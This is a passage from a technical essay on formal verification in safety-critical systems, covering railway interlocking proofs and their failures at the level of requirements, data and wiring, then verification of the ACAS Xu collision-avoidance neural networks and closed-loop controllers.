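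Yet the Danish team and RATP proved that trains could not collide or derail, by making assumptions that avoid these difficulties. The Danish assumption that trains stop at closed signals is reasonable where on-board computers enforce movement limits, but harder to defend where many kinds of train run on lines with coloured light signals. Because the Danish model allows only one train in a section, any station where trains couple at a platform would fail verification.

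The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems. Neither proof rules out accidents in the strict sense that Iliasov and colleagues mean. Both are still valuable because they show that, as long as the assumptions hold, no sequence of events leads to an accident, including sequences that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

Checking rules can also catch problems that these proofs miss. An interlocking without overlaps could pass a proof that assumes trains always stop at red signals, because overlaps are unnecessary if they do. A driver who braked too late might then hit a train just beyond the signal. A check against the British principles would report the missing overlaps.

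Kanso (2012), in *Agda as a Platform for the Development of Verified Railway Interlocking Systems*, combines the two approaches. Agda is a programming language that also checks proofs. Kanso first proved that, if trains obey signals, a chosen set of signalling principles prevents two trains from ever occupying the same region of track. He then used an automatic prover to show that a particular interlocking follows those principles. He applied the method to a modern digital interlocking and to a mechanical one on the Gwili Steam Railway in Wales.

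A pedestrian crossing, which Kanso uses as an introductory example, shows what the first proof adds. The accident to prevent is a car and a pedestrian on the crossing at the same time. The rule is that at least one of the two groups always has a red light. That sounds sufficient, and an expert might well approve it. But a car could enter on green and still be on the crossing when the pedestrians' light turns green. Kanso's proof works because the model makes every car leave one time step after it enters. If *C*(*t*) is the number of cars on the crossing at time *t*, and *e*(*t*) is the number that enter at that time, then:

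*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) + *e*(*t* + 1) − *e*(*t*)

The crossing starts empty, so *C*(*t*) always equals *e*(*t*), and the same holds for pedestrians. Since the lights never let both groups enter at once, cars and pedestrians are never on the crossing together. The term −*e*(*t*) expresses the assumption that no car ever stops on the crossing. Checking only the lights against the rule would not require stating that assumption.

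Kanso's first step depends on the rules, not the station, so engineers could do it once for a whole railway and then check each site with a tool like SafeCap. This step would matter most for a new kind of controller, whose rules are not backed by two centuries of experience. For British main lines it would be a large task, because the principles vary between regions and change over time, and the proof would have to allow for every intentional violation of them.

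## Errors outside the proof: requirements, site data and wiring

Kanso's proof about the pedestrian crossing assumes that no car stops on it. If a car breaks down there, the lights still follow their rule and the proof is still correct, but a pedestrian who walks on green will find a car on the crossing. CLEARSY's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) includes a chart of where a safety-critical system can go wrong. One entry is a wrong program, which is the error that most of the proofs described so far are meant to find. The others are a wrong specification, a wrong description of the environment, wrong operating procedures and faulty hardware. Any of the other four can make a railway unsafe even when the proof about its program is correct.

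### Wrong rules: Hybrid Level 3

Railways normally allow only one train at a time in each detected section of track, so shorter sections let more trains run, but every additional section needs its own detection equipment. A set of European rules called ETCS Hybrid Level 3 avoids the extra equipment by dividing each detected section into "virtual" subsections. Trains report by radio their position and whether they are still complete, because lost wagons would obstruct the track behind them.

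A trackside computer combines these reports with the ordinary track detection to work out the state of each subsection. A subsection can be free, occupied (by a reporting train and nothing else), unknown (no reporting train, but perhaps something else) or ambiguous (a reporting train and perhaps something else). Numbered rules define when a subsection changes state.

In June 2017 the supplier Thales asked the University of Düsseldorf to help build a working version for a demonstration with real trains that December. Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues wrote the rules as a formal model in the B language and ran the model itself as part of the trackside system (*Using a Formal B Model at Runtime*, 2018). They found more than 30 issues along the way and reported them to the people who had written the rules. Many of the issues led to changes in later versions.

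Some of the issues were ambiguities. For example, the document used "integer", its word for a complete train, in two senses. It could mean that the train had just confirmed it was complete, or that the computer still treated it as complete because a timer had not yet run out. One passage allowed the computer to update the position of an "integer" train's rear end, while another forbade this unless the train had just confirmed it was complete. A programmer who followed the first passage and took the word in its looser sense might write software that freed the track behind a train that had just lost its last wagons.

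Another issue was a single wrong word in rule 1A, which changes a subsection from free to unknown. The rule is meant to catch "ghost trains", vehicles on the track that the computer does not know about. Once the detector shows that a section is occupied, two conditions matter:

- M: the computer has not issued full permission to enter the section.
- N: the computer has no train located in the section.

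The document joined these with "or". Hansen and colleagues thought it should have been "and". The difference shows up whenever an ordinary train enters a new section:

| Situation | M | N | "M or N" | "M and N" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown vehicle rolls in, and no train has permission | true | true | ghost train | ghost train |
| A train with permission has just entered, but has not yet reported its new position | false | true | ghost train | no ghost train |
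| The same train has now reported its position | false | false | no ghost train | no ghost train |

Trains report only every few seconds, so the detector usually notices a train before its next report arrives. With "or", the computer would treat every such train as a ghost. With "and", it waits for the report. (Rule 1A would then miss an unknown vehicle that entered while another train had permission, so other rules have to cover that case.)

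The error in rule 1A makes the computer treat clear track as possibly obstructed. This would delay trains but not make them collide, so a proof of safety alone would not have revealed it. The team found it while replaying the document's example scenarios.

A different error was dangerous. To look for such cases, the researchers had added the trains' real positions to their model, alongside the positions recorded by the computer. They then produced a run in which a train without radio contact stood in a subsection that the computer showed as free, so the computer could have given a following train permission to enter it. The cause was a wrong condition for when to stop treating neighbouring subsections as possibly occupied by a ghost train.

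If a supplier had written a program from these rules and proved that it followed them exactly, the program would still have contained the same fault.

An error in a shared standard can also reach the products of every supplier that follows it. This is a particular concern for EULYNX, a European initiative to standardise the interfaces between parts of a signalling system. Its engineers often describe those parts in SysML, a diagram language that is not precise enough for proof. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that researchers have translated SysML descriptions into Event-B, a version of B for modelling whole systems, so they can verify the interlocking logic early in the design.

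### A correct program with an unproved algorithm

Even if the rules are clear, the algorithm meant to implement them may be wrong. Alstom's Urbalis 400, a train control system used on over 100 metro lines, includes a zone controller, a computer that tracks where trains could be. It passes this information to the interlocking, which uses it to decide when to release track and points. Alstom developed the software with the B method, so it had a proof that the code matched its specification.

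That specification described the algorithm for tracking trains but not where the trains really were, so the proof could not show that the algorithm tracked them correctly. In *Property-Based Modelling and Validation of a CBTC Zone Controller in Event-B*, Comptier, Leuschel and colleagues (2019) set out to prove this for the train-tracking function, which has about 12,000 lines of code.

The zone controller represents the places where a train may be by "envelopes", each covering a continuous stretch of track. The interlocking treats any track outside the envelopes as free. The main safety property is therefore that at least one envelope covers every piece of track under a train. To connect this with the software, the researchers split it into two properties:

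- Every train that is in radio contact lies completely inside its own envelope.
- Every train that is not in radio contact lies completely inside envelopes that the controller has not assigned to any particular train.

Suppose an unassigned envelope runs from 100 to 600 metres along a line. Three trains without radio contact stand in it, at 150–200, 300–350 and 500–550 metres. The middle train makes contact, and the controller gives it an envelope from 280 to 370 metres. If this envelope simply replaced the old one, the other two trains would no longer be covered, and the interlocking might treat their track as free and move points under them. The controller must therefore also create two new unassigned envelopes, from 100 to 280 metres and from 370 to 600 metres. If the specification omits these envelopes, a proof that the code matches it cannot reveal that they are missing.

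The team wrote the new model in Event-B and included both the real positions of the trains and the envelopes in the computer's memory. They proved that each function of the controller preserves the two properties, whatever order the functions run in. The proof had a few hundred obligations, and a tool proved about 55 per cent of them automatically. Model checking helped find mistakes before the proof, but it could cover every state only for tiny examples. Three trains on a line with five positions and one set of points already gave 66 million states.

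The proof exposed several errors that led the researchers to adjust their properties, though the paper does not describe a dangerous fault in Alstom's software. The proof covers only one path through the track layout at a time, and it assumes that trains in radio contact report their positions correctly. That assumption is now explicit, so somebody can check it against the design of the on-board computer.

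### New York's book of assumptions

CLEARSY made such assumptions the main product of a project for New York City Transit, which was installing a new Thales train control system on the Flushing line (subway line 7). Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, explain that the team wanted to prove that trains could not collide, derail on wrongly set or unlocked points, or go too fast. The proof covered the whole system, from the algorithms to the drivers' procedures.

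The main property is that every train always has a protection zone. The zones never overlap, and any points inside them are locked. Each train must also be able to stay inside its zone by its own braking. Without this condition, the property would allow two trains to collide exactly where their zones meet, because both would still be inside their zones.

The team recorded everything the proof needed in a "book of assumptions", five documents written in plain English for people who do not know B. The book defines each assumption precisely and lists the kind of expert who can confirm it, such as a specialist in wheel-rail contact, and how to derive tests for it. The operator can recheck the assumptions after any change to the line.

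One example is approach locking, which delays the release of a cancelled route. The proof assumed that a driver can see the signal until the train reaches it and that the interlocking detects any train that passes the signal. But a driver loses sight of a signal slightly before reaching it, and track detection begins slightly beyond it.

Suppose these distances are five metres and three metres, and a train stops with its front in the eight-metre gap. The driver has seen a green signal and cannot see it change to red when the signaller cancels the route. The interlocking has not detected the train beyond the signal, so it unlocks the route when the delay ends. If the driver then sets off, the train can run onto points that the interlocking is free to move. Sabatier and Burdy conclude that the boundary of the detected section must be very close to the signal. The reasoning about the delay is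 simple, but finding this problem required writing the assumption precisely.

Other assumptions are hard to guarantee completely. Trains on the line measure their speed with sensors on two axles, one without a motor or brake and one with a brake but no motor. The team considered the assumption that an axle without a motor can never spin faster than the train is moving. A fast-turning axle could briefly do so on a slippery rail if the train slowed sharply, but the experts considered such cases unrealistic and accepted the assumption.

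Judgements like this have to meet a demanding standard. The most serious accidents must happen less than once in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. If any one of *n* assumptions could cause such an accident by failing, and they fail at rates λ₁ to λₙ, the accident rate λ is limited by:

λ ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

With 100 such assumptions, keeping this limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour means each can fail on average only once in 10¹¹ hours. No test can directly confirm a rate that low, so engineers have to argue for it from physics, redundancy and experience.

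About half the work on the Flushing proof went into discussions with the designers to find the right argument in ordinary language. Modelling and proof in B took about a third, and checking and writing the documents took the rest. The team left the program code and relay circuits of the existing interlocking out of the proof. It assumed, for example, that the circuits imposed the required delay after a cancellation. Including the circuits would have taken more work but could have revealed wiring errors that let the interlocking skip the delay.

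According to ter Beek and colleagues, CLEARSY later reused much of the model for another New York project with a different interlocking, and this reuse greatly reduced the work.

### Checking the site data

A proof about generic software also depends on the data for each site. *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB* gives the example of a program that calculates a train's stopping distance. The proof of its algorithm assumes that the track never slopes by more than 5 per cent. If a line has a slope of 6 per cent, the proof does not apply there, and a train going downhill may need more room than the program allows.

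Siemens had about 300 such assumptions to check for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them because the tables were too large. Engineers checked these by hand, which took about one person-month, and they would have had to repeat the work after every change to the track.

In 2008 Siemens gave the files to a University of Düsseldorf team that had developed a tool called ProB. Besides model checking, ProB can work out whether a formula is true for given data. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues report in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that ProB took about 17 minutes and found four false formulas.

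One of these compared two lists in the data. Judging by the French variable names, the first contains the track sections where a train's presence locks a set of points, and the second contains the sections classified as having points. The lists should be identical, but section 19 was only in the second. If section 19 has points, the missing entry could allow them to move under a train, but if it was in the second list by mistake, the error might be harmless. The tool can show that the lists differ, but an engineer has to find out which one is wrong.

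This test has since become a popular story about formal methods. Lecomte writes in *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* that the data "supposed to contain 3 errors" turned out to contain four. Ter Beek and colleagues similarly write that the testers had corrupted the data on purpose and expected three errors. According to the team that ran the San Juan test, however, Siemens had not told them that there were any errors, and at first they suspected a bug in their own tool. The four errors turned out to be exactly those Siemens had already found by hand. If all three accounts describe the same test, it showed that the tool could replace a month of work, but not that it could find errors people had missed.

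Better evidence for that comes from line 4 in São Paulo, where Leuschel and colleagues report that ProB detected errors that Siemens's existing process had missed. On Paris line 1, ProB checked 2,024 formulas in under five minutes and found 12 false, all of which Siemens corrected before delivery.

Automatic checks are now common because checking by hand is so slow. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) estimates that people usually took more than six months to check 100,000 values against 200 rules. Alstom's tool could check up to 50,000 values against 200 rules in about ten minutes. Some companies run a second, independent tool on the same data in case the first has a fault.

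Manual checking has also had serious failures. In 2019 a French high-speed train went too fast over a set of points at La Milesse, near Le Mans. Lecomte attributes this to data errors that human checkers had missed, and quotes the French accident investigators as calling validation algorithms "essential".

A data checker compares the data with rules and other data. Falampin and colleagues note that somebody still has to make sure the data match the actual track. If the line slopes by 6 per cent but the table gives 4 per cent, the table passes the check.

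### Three failures on the physical railway

Official investigations into three events show what can happen when the computer's information does not match the railway. It is unclear whether anyone had formally verified the logic at any of the sites, so the events illustrate this kind of error but do not show that a proof failed.

On 2 June 2023 an express train approached Bahanaga Bazar station, in the Balasore district of eastern India, with a green signal for the main line. But the points were set for a side track where a loaded goods train was standing. The express ran into the goods train at high speed, and some of the express's derailed coaches struck another passenger train. Nearly 300 people died.

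India's Commissioner of Railway Safety blamed faulty changes to the signalling circuits. Engineers had altered the circuits at a trackside cabin years earlier, and nobody had noticed that some wires were labelled wrongly. On the day of the accident, staff were connecting a new level-crossing barrier. After this work, the interlocking received false information that the points were set for the main line.

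Eriksson's formula for signal 21 shows why correct logic would not have helped. The last part of the formula is:

(left21 ∧ tc2) ∨ (right21 ∧ tc1)

Suppose the points lie to the left, towards track 2, where a train is standing. Because of a wiring error, the interlocking receives left21 = false and right21 = true. Track 1 is free, so tc1 is true. The second bracket is then true, and if the other conditions hold, the signal turns green and sends the next train onto the occupied track. The formula is right and the solver's proof about it would still be valid, but it was wrong to assume that the input for the points matches the position of the rails.

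Fail-safe design did not catch this error either, because it guards against inputs that lose current. A wire connected to the wrong circuit can still carry a current, which the interlocking cannot distinguish from a correct input. The Commissioner also noted that a similar wiring error had occurred at another station in 2022 and that the railway could have prevented the accident by acting on it.

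On the Cambrian line in Wales, drivers read their speed limits from a screen in the cab. On 20 October 2017, a driver reported that a temporary speed restriction was missing from the screen. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the signalling computer had restarted the evening before without loading the temporary restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but one train had approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough time to get clear.

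The designers had intended signallers to check a display after a restart. But the display showed the restrictions as loaded, so the signallers had no way of noticing the fault.

An engineer might have proved the following property of such a computer:

for every restriction *r*: stored(*r*) → sent(*r*)

This means that the computer sends trains every restriction in its memory. After the restart, the memory contained no temporary restrictions, so the property held but gave no protection. The failed assumption was that the computer's memory contained the restrictions staff had imposed. The design also departed from the usual railway principle that missing information should stop or slow trains, because a missing restriction counted as permission to run at normal speed.

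On 29 December 2016, shortly after engineers brought new signalling into use at Cardiff East, near Cardiff Central station, a driver noticed that a set of points ahead lay the wrong way. The train stopped just before reaching them. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the new track layout did not use these points, and they were due for removal later. The project team should have secured them in the right position until then, but it overlooked them. The new interlocking did not control the points or detect their position.

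An interlocking clears a signal only if all the points listed in its data for that route lie the right way. These points were still in the track but not part of the new interlocking, so it could not check them. A program that compares the station's table with its track plan would not detect the omission if the points were missing from both. The assumption that the plan contains every movable rail in the route was false.

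### What engineers can do

Different errors need different checks, and for several of them proof is only part of the answer:

| Error | What engineers do | What somebody still has to judge or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous rules | Write the rules formally before building anything, and replay example situations with the experts | Whether the rules describe what the railway needs |
| Wrong algorithm | Prove it in a model that includes the real positions of trains | Whether real trains, drivers and equipment behave as in the model |
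| Wrong site data | Check the data automatically against the assumptions of the generic proof | Whether the data match the track |
| Wrong wiring | Verify the circuit diagrams, then test the installed circuits after every change | Whether the labels and diagrams are still up to date |
| Data missing after a restart | Keep trains stopped or slow until an independent check confirms the data | Whether the check is really independent of the fault |
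| Equipment missing from the plan | Walk the route and compare it with the plan before trains run | Whether temporary and disused equipment is secure |

RATP has extended the proof closer to the physical wiring. *RBS2HLL* (Aber and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that translates relay circuit diagrams into a model for the Paris proof tools. The model allows a relay contact that should close to stay open, but assumes that one that should open does so, because railway relays have to meet this requirement. Any property proved from the model therefore holds even if some contacts fail to close.

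On a section of Paris metro line 6 with 11 routes, the tool found every fault the engineers had planted and no new ones. On a larger interlocking at the end of line 14, where work had only just begun, it found two wiring errors in the diagrams. This is useful, but the tool would not catch a wire that an installer had connected to the wrong terminal. To find that error, someone has to move the points, look at the rails and compare their position with what the interlocking reports.

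Engineers can use a proof of the logic to identify what they need to inspect, but the proof cannot replace this inspection. The resulting list covers only the accidents they set out to prevent. Sabatier and Burdy point out that their proof covers collisions, derailments and speeding, but does not protect passengers from fire, smoke or electrocution. People have to decide which dangers matter, and how rare each must be, before anyone can write a property to prove.

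## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: proving properties of a trained controller

The railway proofs concerned rules that people had written. The trained controller that researchers have tried hardest to verify is a set of 45 small neural networks for keeping unmanned aircraft apart. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft when and how sharply to turn away from another one. Its designers first computed the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a table. The table took more than 2 GB, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. The networks, which were trained to reproduce the table, need less than 3 MB.

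A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every situation between them. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove properties of these networks for every input in a region.

### Five inputs and five scores

Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby "intruder":

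- ρ: the distance between them, in feet.
- θ: the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading.
- ψ: the intruder's heading, also measured from the aircraft's own.
- *v*: the aircraft's speed, in feet per second.
- *w*: the intruder's speed.

Each network outputs five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score and repeats the calculation every second. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

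Katz and colleagues stated ten properties. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. With angles in radians, it reads:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ *v* ≥ 980 ∧ *w* ≥ 960 → "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

A value of ψ close to π (3.14) means the two aircraft have opposite headings. The verifier looks for an input that meets the conditions on the left and breaks the requirement on the right, as Eriksson's solver looked for values that broke the rule for signal 21. Eriksson's variables were true or false, but these are continuous, so no tool can try every input.

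### Splitting a network into cases

Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (it is "off"). If we knew which units were on, the network would only multiply by constants and add, and a standard method called linear programming could quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

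A network with two units shows how a verifier avoids most of these patterns. Let the input be *x*, and let the units and the output be:

- *p* = max(0, *x*)
- *q* = max(0, −*x*)
- *y* = *p* + *q*

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 2, and we want to prove that *y* is at most 2.5. The simplest approach is to bound each unit separately. The largest possible *p* is 2 and the largest possible *q* is 1, so *y* is at most 3, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. To reach 3, *x* would have to be 2 and −1 at the same time, so the apparent violation is a false alarm, like the ones that unreachable states cause in railway proofs.

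The verifier now splits the problem according to the sign of *x*:

- If *x* is at least 0, then *p* = *x* and *q* = 0, so *y* is at most 2.
- If *x* is below 0, then *p* = 0 and *q* = −*x*, so *y* is at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof. Two units allow four patterns, but two cases were enough.

Current tools can often do without the split, because they bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. For *x* between −1 and 2, *p* is never above 2(*x* + 1)/3 and *q* is never above (2 − *x*)/3. Adding the two gives:

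*y* ≤ (*x* + 4)/3 ≤ 2

This works because both lines refer to the same *x*. Over many layers the lines fit less and less well, so the tool splits units where the bounds are still too loose and recalculates the bounds.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, instead searches for a violation while letting some units temporarily break the on/off rule. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10 per cent of the units, the rest often had only one possible setting left.

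### The results in 2017

The ten properties and their results were as follows. The last column gives computing time, without the cases that Reluplex failed to decide.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | held for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
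| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | undecided | – |
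| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | failed | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | held | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 6 |

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and this was judged acceptable. Like some British signalling rules, the property was stricter than safety required.

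For Property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The planned remedy was to retrain the network. Unlike repairing one term in an interlocking's formula, retraining can change every parameter of a network, so all its other properties need new proofs.

### Verifiers in 2026

Developers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

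The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy problem. The 2026 set tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. Three tools decided every case within the 116-second limit, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. Some failures may be harmless, because the set includes networks to which Katz and colleagues had not applied properties 2, 3 and 4. PyRAT, one of the three tools, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 cases, which appear to test property 1 on every network. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours on each of the 41 it could prove. Faster hardware explains part of this difference, but the methods have also improved greatly. Vibecheck, another of the three, came second in the competition overall, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months.

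Results on other networks vary widely:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Filters for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 (one tool reported 200) |
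| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |

As with interlockings, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network here has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties, although some of them allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they contain operations more complicated than on/off units, and their designers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove. For the traffic signs, all 36 decided cases were violations, so no tool proved any property.

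Most of the image properties concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input **x** if it gives the same answer for every input **x′** that differs from **x** by at most δ in each number. For a photograph, this means that slightly changing the brightness of any of the pixels never changes the classification. The property does not establish that the classification is right, and it does not cover photographs unlike the ones tested. Eriksson's requirement covers every state of the interlocking, but nobody can write a similar formula for "every picture of a stop sign", so researchers prove robustness around sample pictures instead.

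Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, also reported at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This matters for the vision transformers, where a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. The designers of this set had removed most properties with easily found counterexamples, so it is unclear whether the extra 77 answers are correct.

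RATP dealt with this problem by having a separate program check every line of the solver's proof. Ladner and colleagues say that research on such proofs for neural networks is growing, but that requiring them in the competition is a longer-term goal.

### Proofs and rounding

An interlocking program works with true and false values, so its computer can evaluate a formula exactly as the proof does. A neural network works with fractions, which a computer has to round, so a correct proof about the network may not hold when the computer runs it.

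Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000. Suppose a network adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000. A verifier using exact arithmetic gets 1, and can prove that the output is always at least 0.5. The computer gets 0, so the network violates the property every time it runs. Another computer might do the subtraction before adding 1 and get the right answer, so the same network can satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, although somebody could build one that does. Much smaller rounding errors can still change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

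Verifiers usually round their own calculations too, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result, so their 2017 results were, strictly speaking, very strong evidence rather than proofs.

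Rounding also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since other software could still give a different result in a borderline case.

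Two other remedies suit a safety-critical controller better. A verifier can widen its bounds to allow for every rounding error, and PyRAT's developers say it does this when running on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require a margin, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than rounding could account for. Either way, engineers have to specify in the safety case the software and hardware that will run the network, which the verifier may not have modelled.

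### Collisions despite proved properties

Property 3 holds for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, but it does little to prevent a collision. It applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same height, any advice comes too late. Their safety depends on the advice the system gave over the previous minute and how the aircraft responded.

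To answer that question, a proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the aircraft it steers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under very favourable assumptions. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the steered aircraft follows all advice immediately and exactly. A collision means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

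Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the researchers can simply run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its units. It also avoids the problem of rounding inside the network, because they use the outputs it really produces. The search then works backwards from the accident, as Eisner's tool did from its bad states:

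1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. On the coarsest grid there were 1,267,200.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each kind of advice.
3. Keep only the positions in which a network really gives that advice.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which proves the group impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

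The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such paths on the original networks, without the grid, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Turning earlier might solve this. In a more worrying encounter, an intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path and causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

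A third collision probably results from how angles are encoded in the network's input. The direction directly behind the aircraft can be written as either π or −π, which are at opposite ends of the input range. When the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft a few seconds before the collision, the advice jumped from "weak left" to "strong right".

None of this contradicts the 2017 proofs, because each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by one network, in part of its input range. An encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new decision every second and frequent switches between networks, and every decision in it could satisfy all ten properties. British signalling principles also concern individual decisions, but long experience supports them, and Kanso's proof supports one set, whereas the ten ACAS Xu properties had no such experience or proof to support them.

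Random simulation finds such collisions much less reliably. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same height, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. In another 150 million, the vertical separation shrank, and only about one in 21 million ended in a collision. The simulated collisions also involved only slow aircraft. At equal height, the fastest aircraft to collide flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

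Bak and Tran did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, though designers could build one. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between checks. The researchers say known methods could close this gap.

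### Following a closed loop forwards

Most tools for verifying closed loops work forwards from a set of possible states. They bound the controller's output, calculate where the system could be after the next step, and repeat. But any looseness in the bounds can grow with every step.

Suppose a vehicle's position *x*, measured from the middle of its lane, is between −1 and 1, and each second a controller moves it by *u* = −*x*/2. Its distance from the middle halves every second, so after ten seconds it is at most 0.001. A tool that bounds *u* separately uses only the fact that *u* is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for *x* + *u*. The range grows by half every second. After ten seconds the bound on the distance is 58, which is useless, because the calculation leaves out the fact that *u* always points back towards the middle. Better tools keep *u* as a formula in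 *x*, like the straight lines in the two-unit example, but for a complicated controller the formula is only approximate and the range can still grow.

This helps explain why the standard problems are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop problems, the same ones as the year before. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2 and a position between 10 and 11, and the tools check whether it stays far enough back for five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. Another problem uses a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks of 100 units each, and the problem assumes that the intruder does not manoeuvre.

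If a proof is to cover more than a few seconds, a learned controller needs an inductive invariant, as the Danish railway line did.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The Dutch interlockings were easy to verify partly because their rules were robust and a violation depended on only a few inputs. In an ACAS Xu network, by contrast, every unit receives a value from every unit in the layer before, so in general each score depends on all five inputs and all 300 units.

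Within a small region of inputs, however, many units never switch between on and off, and a verifier does not have to split those. This is a weaker kind of locality, and it depends on how the network happens to represent its function. Suppose the input *x* of a unit lies between 1 and 2. The unit max(0, *x*) is then always on. We can replace it with:

1.5 + max(0, *x* − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − *x*)

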